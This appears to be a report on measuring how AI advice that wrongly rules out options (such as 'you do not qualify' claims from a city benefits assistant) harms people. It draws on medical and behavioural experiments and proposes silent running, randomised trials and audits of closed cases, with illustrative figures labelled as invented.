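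The success of the single recommendation is odd because the recommended plan was usually not a top-rated one. Physicians chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and poor recommendations influenced this choice about as much as good ones. But physicians also adjusted the recommended plan. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring plan, one that differed by a single step in either the fluids or the drugs, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians, though this rise on its own could be chance. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. In the cases with poor recommendations, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

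Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments described rethinking a case because of the AI, including one who wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Five of the seven had received a single recommendation. On a questionnaire after each case, physicians given a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

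Sivaraman and colleagues had expected that a physician who saw her own choice on the list of high-risk plans to avoid might look at the patient again. But 23 physicians in the group shown that list commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. "Avoid this" or "you do not qualify" gives people much less to compare with their own plan and adjust than a recommendation does. An assistant that rules something out might therefore do less damage if it also named the best alternative, though none of these experiments tested this.

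### Good suggestions that people leave out

People also fail to use good options that an AI has recommended. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians each wrote management plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They handled two cases with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. On average, plans scored better when AI was allowed, but still below those of leading models working alone. The physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that appeared in their chat transcripts. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's responses in those chats.

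Nobody had told the physicians that these options were unnecessary, so advice ruling them out didn't cause the omissions. Some physicians hardly used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case when they used it. Others may have intended to do things they didn't write down, such as routine counselling and follow-up, which the grader would count as omissions. So a deployer that finds an option missing from a final plan can't assume that the assistant ruled it out, or that a better assistant would have put it there.

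Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a similar gap among 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined having symptoms at home, decided how urgently to seek care, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

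When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the chatbot. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. Part of the problem was that participants left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were relevant.

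The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which had no chatbot, as among chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users named one, just under half of the control group did. Because assignment was random, using a chatbot probably led some people to overlook a condition they would otherwise have considered. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of urgency. About 43% of all answers were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

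Some of the chatbots' advice ruled out care that the person needed. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but chatbots advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the rates may be out of date. Their warning about simulated users will probably stay valid longer. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did, and they did well in different scenarios. A city that used simulated residents to estimate how many people give up after a wrong "no" could be badly misled.

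### Wrong answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less aware that they don't know something. That awareness can prompt people to check. For example, someone who realises that she doesn't know whether she qualifies for a benefit has a reason to phone the benefits office. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

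In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows how often people said "I don't know", left the answer blank or typed something meaningless:

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI available, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
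| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI gave more answers but got fewer right. Without payment, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have led some participants to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have answered correctly, and others when they would have admitted they didn't know. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

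Payment helped a little in experiment 3. People who could lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and the share of correct answers among AI users rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no significant evidence of this.

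The researchers expect the effect to appear wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer. That is plausible for "you do not qualify", but people lose much less by being wrong about a cartoon turtle, even at ten cents a question, than by making a wrong decision about childcare. The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, or whether the people who rejected it had checked elsewhere.

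### Where people give way

These experiments measure different things, but they become easier to compare if one asks how many right decisions the failed advice cost:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{\text{right decisions without the aid}-\text{right decisions when the aid fails}}{\text{right decisions without the aid}}$$

| What the aid did | Right without it | Right when it failed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
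| Gave no warning about a dangerous medicine | 50.9% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Gave a false warning about a safe medicine | 92.6% | 35.7% | 61% |
| Gave a wrong score for a condition the patient had | 69% | 59% | 14% |
| Openly withheld its score for such a condition | 69% | 58% | 16% |
| Listed a good sepsis plan as one to avoid | 15.5% | 4.1% | 74% |
| Gave a wrong answer about a film | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% |

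For sepsis, "right" here means choosing the good plan on the list, though other plans could be equally good. All the shares are net of any wrong decisions that a failed aid happened to correct, so the real losses may be larger.

The experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why the results range from 14% to 74%. One plausible explanation is that people followed the AI more often when doing so took less effort. A student who received a false alert could just remove the medicine, but had to enter a reason to keep it. A physician could skip one of 16 sepsis plans without any extra work, and someone answering a film question only had to copy the AI's answer. The clinicians treating respiratory failure saw a score rather than an instruction, and still had to decide on each treatment themselves. Effort could also explain why physicians and patients ignored so many good suggestions,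 since using a suggestion meant understanding it and writing it down. If this is right, residents should be especially likely to follow wrong closing claims about benefits, because not applying is the easiest thing they can do.

The city can't put any of these percentages straight into the working formula. The formula uses the chance that a wrong claim stops an entitled person, whether or not she would have applied, so the city has to multiply the share lost by the proportion who would have applied without the claim. If that proportion is 30%, a wrong claim stops 4.5 people in 100 when the share lost is 15%, and 22.5 in 100 when it is 75%. With 500 wrong claims a month and a benefit worth $4,000, the monthly loss is $90,000 at the lower share and $450,000 at the higher one.

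### Asking for the person's own view first

A common proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already written "start antibiotics" would have to change her mind to drop them, which might make her look at the evidence again.

The closest evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved accuracy overall, but wrong AI estimates led experts to reverse initially correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common,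 but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

An earlier independent judgement doesn't make people immune to wrong advice. The experiment can't show whether judging alone first helps, because every expert did so and there was no comparison group. The two-week gap also makes it a poor test of the proposal, since experts may not remember their earlier estimates, let alone feel committed to them.

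The other experiments offer only hints about whether it helps to think before seeing the AI's advice. In the film experiments, people rarely said "I don't know", and they said it about as often when they had to request the AI's answer as when it appeared automatically. Giving people a chance to think first apparently does little if they don't have to take it. Two of the sepsis physicians who received lists of plans to avoid said they would have preferred to see the list after making an initial decision, but nobody tested that order.

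Asking people for their own judgement first could also do harm. Correct alerts reduced the share of dangerous medicines that students missed from 49.1% to 8.3%, and students who had already committed to a prescription might have overridden some of those alerts. Asking first also does little for people who have no view of their own. The mother with the four-year-old, for example, asked the assistant because she didn't know the rules, so she would have had no judgement to give.

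A proper test would ask a random half of the participants for their own view first, then give some people in each half a wrong "no" and others a correct one. The correct answers would show whether asking first also makes people reject good advice. If a wrong "no" stops 20% of people who aren't asked first and 14% of those who are, the city would need to give a wrong "no" to about 610 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The city should use volunteers and invented households, because it can't deliberately mislead real residents.

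Even if asking first does not protect anyone, it could help with measurement. An assistant that asks "Were you planning to apply?" before it answers creates a record of what the person intended, which the city's logs lack. Many people who plan to apply never do, so the city would have to compare residents who received a closing claim with similar residents who did not. The question might also prompt a few people to apply.

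### What vignettes cannot show

All the medical experiments in which people made treatment decisions used vignettes, which are short written cases that stand in for real patients. With vignettes, everyone faces the same decision with a known right answer, but vignettes differ from real work in ways that could make the measured losses too large or too small.

The aids failed far more often than a deployer would tolerate. In the prescribing and respiratory experiments, they failed in about half of the aided cases, and half of the lists of sepsis plans to avoid wrongly included a good plan. Participants may have noticed this and become more careful. If an assistant is right 95% of the time when it rules out an option, its users have much less reason to be suspicious, and a wrong claim might stop more of them from pursuing a good option than it would in an experiment.

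In real work, people may also reconsider an option that was ruled out. A pharmacist may question a missing medicine, or a doctor may think again when a patient isn't improving. The sepsis physicians chose a plan for only four hours, after which a real physician would reassess the patient. A resident's sister may tell her to apply anyway. A vignette ends at the decision, so an option counts as lost even if someone would have reconsidered it the next day.

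Participants also read a tidy summary instead of gathering information as they would in practice, and in the sepsis experiment they typically decided in under two minutes. Twenty-two of those physicians commented that details such as a bedside examination would have influenced their decisions. A doctor who can see that her patient is struggling to breathe may be less likely to withhold treatment on the AI's advice, but she may also have ten other patients and no time to question that advice.

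Participants in these experiments are rarely typical users. More than 80% of the sepsis physicians worked in academic settings, and 78% rated themselves as experts in treating the condition. Participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers, and most were paid to complete the task. Outside an experiment, a resident who reads "you do not qualify" on her phone during a work break can close the page without deciding anything, and nobody expects an answer from her.

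## Trials and silent running in working services

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a figure from an experiment may not hold in a working service. Deployers therefore have good reason to measure losses in their own services.

Two designs can be used on live cases. *Silent running* records the AI's output without showing it to anyone. A *randomised holdout* randomly assigns some people to get the usual advice and others to get none or a different form of it.

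### Silent running

*STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent running in pathology, specifies that the AI should stay unchanged during the test and work on live cases in the place where staff will eventually use it. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

A chatbot is harder to run silently than a program that reads scans, because a resident who types a question expects an answer. The city could use its telephone line instead. Suppose staff enter each caller's household details on a form, and for a month the assistant processes the forms without showing anyone its answers. It makes closing claims about 2,000 callers, of whom 300 apply and 40 receive an award (all figures invented).

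Those 40 claims were wrong, and each concerned someone who applied without having seen it. Showing the claims could therefore have led to at most 40 fewer awards among these callers than the telephone line did. The loss would be smaller if some of the 40 would have ignored the claim, but silent running can't show how many, since nobody read it. Most of the claims also remain unchecked, because the 1,700 callers who didn't apply have no decision on file (the problem of selective labels). The city knows only that at least 2% of the claims were wrong.

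Silent running can also reveal that live cases differ from developers' test cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from earlier data that the system's thresholds needed resetting. Such thresholds determine which scans an AI treats as clear, so a hospital that had shown the results immediately might have received too many false reassurances or too few correct ones. Differences can also emerge later. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform where a model runs silently before clinicians see its output, and returns to silent running if a monitored measure crosses a set threshold.

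Some services reveal the AI's answer only after the user has made a decision. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore finalised each decision before they could ask the chatbot about it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

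If the feedback wrongly ruled out an option, the option would be in the draft but not in the revision. This comparison needs fewer cases than a holdout because there are both versions for every patient. But it works only for users who can draft a plan, and writing the draft may make them harder to sway.

### The Penda Health study

In early 2025, Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, combined silent running with random assignment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the network's tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's record whenever the clinician finishes an important field. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up, which warns of a serious problem. A yellow bell marks optional advice. A green tick means that the AI found nothing to flag, which is close to a closing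 claim.

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits between 30 January and 18 April, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The tool ran in "shadow mode" for the second group, logging every alert it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The reductions below are for the main study period, which began on 1 March.

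| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% interval) | Error rate when the AI's last response was green |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 14.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 33.6% |

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every type, but a green response, meaning the AI had no remaining concerns, was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the response for treatment was green. For tests, the error rate was about the same after a green response as after a red one (29.4%). The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which may have made the difference between colours look smaller.

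Penda learned from the hidden alerts that clinicians were ignoring the visible ones. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had changed little. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached the clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

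Hiding the green tick from some clinicians could also show whether reassurance makes clinicians less careful. A deployer would compare later errors between clinicians who saw the tick and those who didn't, using only visits in which the AI's first response was green. Selecting visits by the last response would be misleading, because clinicians who see alerts often revise the record until the response turns green.

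Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Reviewers checked what the AI had said in each case, including what it had said in shadow mode:

| What the review found | Alerts hidden | Alerts available to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| The AI raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm | 3, including one death | 3, including one death |
| The AI failed to suggest a safer alternative | 0 | 3 |
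| The AI could not have helped, for example because the record lacked key details | 2 | 1 |

The three failures to suggest something safer involved a misdiagnosed ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues conclude that the AI did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. That is a reasonable reading of the records, but reviewing single cases can't show whether a clinician checked less carefully because she expected the AI to catch mistakes. Comparing the two groups could show this, but five reports in one and seven in the other are far too few. The reports also cover only problems that somebody noticed.

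OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A later trial of nearly the same tool, with funding from the Gates Foundation, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 randomly assigned clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Better records and plans therefore didn't clearly improve patients' health.

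One of that trial's secondary results could be a sign that AI advice wrongly ruled out options. Clinicians identified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes with AI and 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI may have recognised that some patients already had diabetes. False reassurance from the AI would also lower the percentage, and so could chance, since the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

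### Missed cancers in mammography

Studies of computer-aided mammography can count missed cancers because cancer registries record women who are diagnosed after a clear scan. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) used American registries to check 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009. The software of that time marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

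The result was worse among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. They detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer when the software leaves it unmarked. But they urge caution about the result for these 107 radiologists because it comes from a subgroup. The radiologists also used the software at some workplaces and not at others, rather than by random assignment, so other differences between the workplaces may have affected the result.

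The best recent data for studying the effects of a reassuring "normal" from AI come from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read each woman's images. The AI also assessed every woman's images, and each radiologist chose whether to use viewing software that included it. After adjustment for these choices, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did.

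The AI tagged 57% of the examinations "normal", which is a closing claim. The tags exist for both groups, so it is possible to compare how many cancers radiologists found despite the tag:

| Examinations tagged "normal" | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
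| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

At the second group's rate, radiologists in the first group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag could have caused them to miss the other 16. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those where the AI gave no opinion. However, they recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags than the second group did, which doesn't suggest careless reading. The difference in cancers could also be due to chance. Radiologists could see the tag in a list before they chose a viewer, and the AI viewer initially lacked a useful zoom feature. A radiologist who noticed something odd may therefore have switched to the ordinary viewer, and that cancer would then have been counted in the second group.

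Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the AI helped them find many more. It also warned them when they had judged a highly suspicious image to be clear, and those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The table can't include cancers that everyone missed, which take two or three years of follow-up to appear. A randomised trial in Sweden has since counted such cancers.

### Low risk scores in child protection

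When someone reports possible child abuse in the United States, social workers decide whether to investigate, and a family they screen out may never learn of the report. Some agencies give these workers an algorithm's risk score. A low score resembles a closing claim because it suggests that nobody needs to visit.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with 4,681 referrals in which teams could consult a score for randomly selected families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change. The score helped teams choose better which families to visit, though they didn't simply follow it. The trial could measure this effect because it used hospital records, which also cover children whom no investigator visited, rather than the agency's own files, which would have had selective labels.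 A city could similarly look for harm in records kept by others, such as eviction filings among households that its assistant turned away.

Evidence on the effect of low scores is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals when scores were available, though the effect faded over time. By contrast, a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that scores led to more services and foster placements for children at the highest predicted risk but changed little for those at lower risk. A fall in investigations isn't necessarily harmful, because many of those avoided may have been unnecessary.

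### A trial for the benefits assistant

The city can run a trial without switching its assistant off. Whenever the assistant is about to tell a user that she doesn't qualify, the software randomly chooses between two endings. One is the usual closing claim. The other adds a way to check it, such as a link to the application and a caseworker's telephone number. A user who asks again should get the same ending. The results for one month's 10,000 closing claims (invented) might be:

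| | Usual claim | Claim with a route to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Awards | 110 (2.2%) | 150 (3.0%) |

The difference is 0.8 percentage points. Its 95% interval is:

$$0.008\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.022\times0.978}{5000}+\frac{0.030\times0.970}{5000}}\approx0.008\pm0.006$$

The true difference is therefore probably between 0.2 and 1.4 points. For every 10,000 closing claims, the usual ending leads to about 80 fewer awards, with a plausible range of 20 to 140. At $4,000 an award, that is $320,000 a month, with a range of about $70,000 to $570,000.

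The percentages must cover everyone in each group, including people who ignored the link. If the city compared people who used the link with people who didn't, the difference would mostly show that motivated people get more awards.

At least 150 of the second group's 5,000 users qualified, so at least 3% of the claims were wrong. If the true share is 5%, each group has 250 entitled users, and 100 of those in the second group did not get an award even though they had a route to check. The 80 awards are therefore the part of the loss that a better ending would prevent.

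They also don't exactly measure the loss compared with no advice, because the link may prompt some people to apply who would never have done so on their own. A third group that receives no statement about eligibility could settle this.

A route to check has drawbacks too. If applications rose from 300 to 500 in the second group, the 200 extra applications would have produced 40 awards and about 160 refusals. The city should report both figures.

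### When wrong claims are rare

With 5,000 users in each group, the trial has only about a 71% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points. For an 80% chance, the number needed in each group is:

$$n=\frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the award rates in the two groups. The number grows quickly as the loss becomes rarer:

| Awards, usual claim | Awards, route to check | Users per group | Months needed at 10,000 claims a month |
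|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 3.0% | 6,200 | 1.2 |
| 1.1% | 1.5% | 12,600 | 2.5 |
| 0.22% | 0.30% | 63,600 | 13 |
| 2.2% | 2.4% | 88,200 | 18 |

Halving both award rates doubles the required size of the trial. The last row requires an even larger trial because just as many people get an award despite the claim, but only a quarter as many lose one. The city has to detect a small loss among many awards that would have happened anyway.

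The Kenyan trial had the same difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Simulations later suggested that detecting modest differences in rarer events would take more than 100,000 patients. The team also multiplied the planned sample size by 1.5 because they randomised clinicians instead of patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information.

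The city can keep its trial small by randomising users only when a closing claim is about to appear. If one conversation in five contains such a claim, randomising every conversation would shrink the difference between the groups to a fifth and require at least 25 times as many users. The city could also test only claims that are more likely to be wrong, such as those about households just above an income limit, but the result would then apply only to those claims. Counting applications instead of awards would give an answer sooner, although many of the extra applicants might not qualify.

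### Spillover and users who expect the AI

A trial understates the effect of advice if the advice also reaches the comparison group. Penda's two groups of clinicians worked in the same clinics, and one clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". In the later trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. In the city, a resident with the caseworker's number may pass it to her neighbour. Randomising whole neighbourhoods would reduce this, but the city would then need more users because neighbours resemble each other.

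Spillover can also make the loss look too large. If the city can fund only a fixed number of childcare places, each extra award in one group may push another family down the waiting list. The trial would show 40 more awards, but giving everyone the link would create no new places. The city should check whether a benefit is capped before it multiplies the difference by 10,000.

People also adapt to an AI. An early version of Penda's tool showed nothing when it detected no problems, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick so they would stop waiting. Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group.

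These changes affect what a holdout measures. If the city takes the assistant away from people who have used it for a year, they may assume it would have told them about any benefit they could get, and they may have forgotten how to check the rules themselves. Their results would show the effect of losing the assistant, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. New users make a better holdout group, and the city should tell them plainly that nobody has checked their eligibility. It should also report results month by month, since the effect of the child-protection scores faded.

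### Withholding advice that may help

One patient who died in the Penda study was a young adult with chest pain. The AI had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Penda was introducing the tool to half of its clinicians first, and the ethics committee required no consent beyond the clinics' general form because the study didn't change the care patients would have received during that rollout. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients and clinicians, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.

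A phased introduction is a fair defence of random assignment, but a weaker defence of recording a warning that nobody reads. A deployer could have someone review the most serious hidden alerts immediately and intervene, which would distort the comparison slightly, and only in a few cases. By contrast, hiding a wrong claim that an option is ruled out protects people from it. In the city's silent run, the hidden answers that could have helped are those saying "you do qualify", and staff could contact those callers once the test ends.

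Approval requirements vary. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent running in American medical research typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the review board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device. Singapore General Hospital classed its chatbot test as a quality assessment that needed no ethics review.

The benefits trial is easier to defend than a trial that removes an aid, because everyone gets at least the existing service and the city doesn't yet know whether the link does more good than harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting stopping criteria before a limited rollout begins. The city might stop early if the link clearly increases awards. Early checks should use a stricter statistical threshold, because checking the data repeatedly makes false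 alarms more likely. After stopping, the city should send the link to everyone who received only the usual claim, while they still have time to apply.

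## Sampling and following up the cases that advice closed

The trial with two endings measures how many awards a better closing claim would save, but it takes thousands of users and doesn't show which claims were wrong. Auditing closed cases is a quicker way to estimate the share of wrong claims. The city picks some cases at random, has experts decide each one afresh, and counts how often they disagree with the assistant.

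### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the city draws 300 of last month's 10,000 closing claims at random. A clerk removes the assistant's answer from each conversation and leaves what the resident typed. A benefits expert then decides whether the household could have received the benefit and whether applying was worth the trouble. The city compares the expert's decision with the assistant's only afterwards.

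Reviewing complaints or odd-looking conversations would reveal only the errors that somebody had already noticed, though it would be easier than sampling. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, early studies of diagnostic error in medicine also relied on known cases, such as malpractice claims, which tended to be the more harmful ones.

If the experts find that 6 of the 300 claims were wrong, the estimated share is 2%, or 200 claims a month. With so few errors in the sample, the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval, which suits rare events, is:

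$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share found wrong (0.02), *n* is the number reviewed (300), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 0.9% to 4.3%, or 92 to 429 wrong claims a month. The more familiar method adds and subtracts the same margin, which can put the lower limit below zero when errors are rare. For example, a U.S. Department of Labor template report for a similar audit of unemployment benefits shows an error rate of 0.76% plus or minus 1.48 points.

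The city can now put the 200 wrong claims into the loss formula. Suppose a wrong claim has a 0.4 chance of stopping an entitled person and the average award is $1,800 (new invented figures). The monthly loss is 200 × 0.4 × $1,800 = $144,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about $66,000 to $309,000. Uncertainty about the 0.4 widens that range further, and the audit can't reduce it.

An audit of 300 closing claims that finds no errors is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 wrong claims and a loss of $72,000 a month. If 1% of all closing claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed, so the city would need 3,000 clean cases to lower that limit to 0.1%.

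The city can reach such numbers more cheaply by repeating the audit every month. After a year at the same error rate, it would have 72 wrong claims out of 3,600 and an interval of 1.6% to 2.5%. Combining the months makes sense only if the assistant and the benefit rules have changed little.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have the best-developed version of this audit. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The collections may include millions of emails, so software selects the documents that are probably relevant, and nobody reads most of the rest. The side that requested the documents can't complain about a particular missing email because it doesn't know the email exists.

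People who search such collections can badly misjudge how much they have missed. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the documents from a case about a train accident. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, anyone who checked only those documents would have thought the search had gone well.

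In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is the *elusion rate*. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over fans worn around the neck, in which an order required one side to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. Software selects 100,000 documents, including 55,000 relevant ones, and discards the other 900,000, including 45,000 relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 5% (45,000 of 900,000), but the search has missed 45% of the relevant documents.

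Grossman and Cormack give the extreme example of a search that finds nothing. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that search has an elusion rate of 1%. They conclude that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information". Pennsylvania's benefits website, which told every test household that it was ineligible for childcare, had an elusion rate of only 4.6%.

Their conclusion is too harsh for a deployer that wants to estimate a loss. They note that multiplying the elusion rate by the number of discarded documents gives the number missed, and the loss formula uses that number. To calculate the assistant's recall, though, the city must also know how many entitled households the assistant correctly encouraged. With 200 wrongly turned away, recall would be 75% if it encouraged 600 others and 95% if it encouraged 3,800.

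Grossman and Cormack's protocol checks accepted and rejected documents together, using a sample of 400 that the search identified as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The documents are shuffled, and a lawyer familiar with the case labels each one without knowing which group it came from. The results from each sample are then scaled up to the full group. For instance, if 4 of the 1,600 excluded documents were relevant and the software had excluded 800,000 in total, it would have missed about 2,000 relevant documents.

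The city should mix the closed cases with perhaps 100 households that the assistant encouraged to apply. If the experts saw only closed cases, they would soon realise that the assistant had said "no" to all of them, and hiding its answers would achieve little.

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, recommend a second step. After the blind review, the reviewers see the cases where they disagreed with the original classification and may change their minds, with every change logged. This catches careless mistakes but biases the estimate, because reviewers reconsider only disagreements, so every change brings them closer to the software. If a city's experts find six wrong claims and are then persuaded to drop three, the estimated loss falls by half. The city should also have them recheck some of the cases where they agreed with the assistant, and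 publish the figures from before and after this second step.

### A standing audit of refused benefits

The American unemployment system has run a similar audit since 2001. Every state must draw random samples of the claims it has refused. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets the sample at 150 a year for each of three kinds of refusal: the worker had earned too little, had left the job for a disqualifying reason, or had failed to meet an ongoing condition such as looking for work. Investigators re-examine the reason for each refusal and can collect new evidence from the worker and the employer.

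*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over the past ten years were wrong. In 2023, 11.3% of refusals for low earnings were wrong nationally, compared with 34.8% in Georgia.

The audit grew out of a pilot in five states in 1997 and 1998. Woodbury and Vroman (2000), in *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, found that 16% of refusals for low earnings were wrong, whereas only 0.6% of payments went to people who had earned too little to qualify. Judging a benefits system by its payments alone would therefore be misleading. The two percentages don't give the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong payments, because the first is a share of refusals and the second a share of payments.

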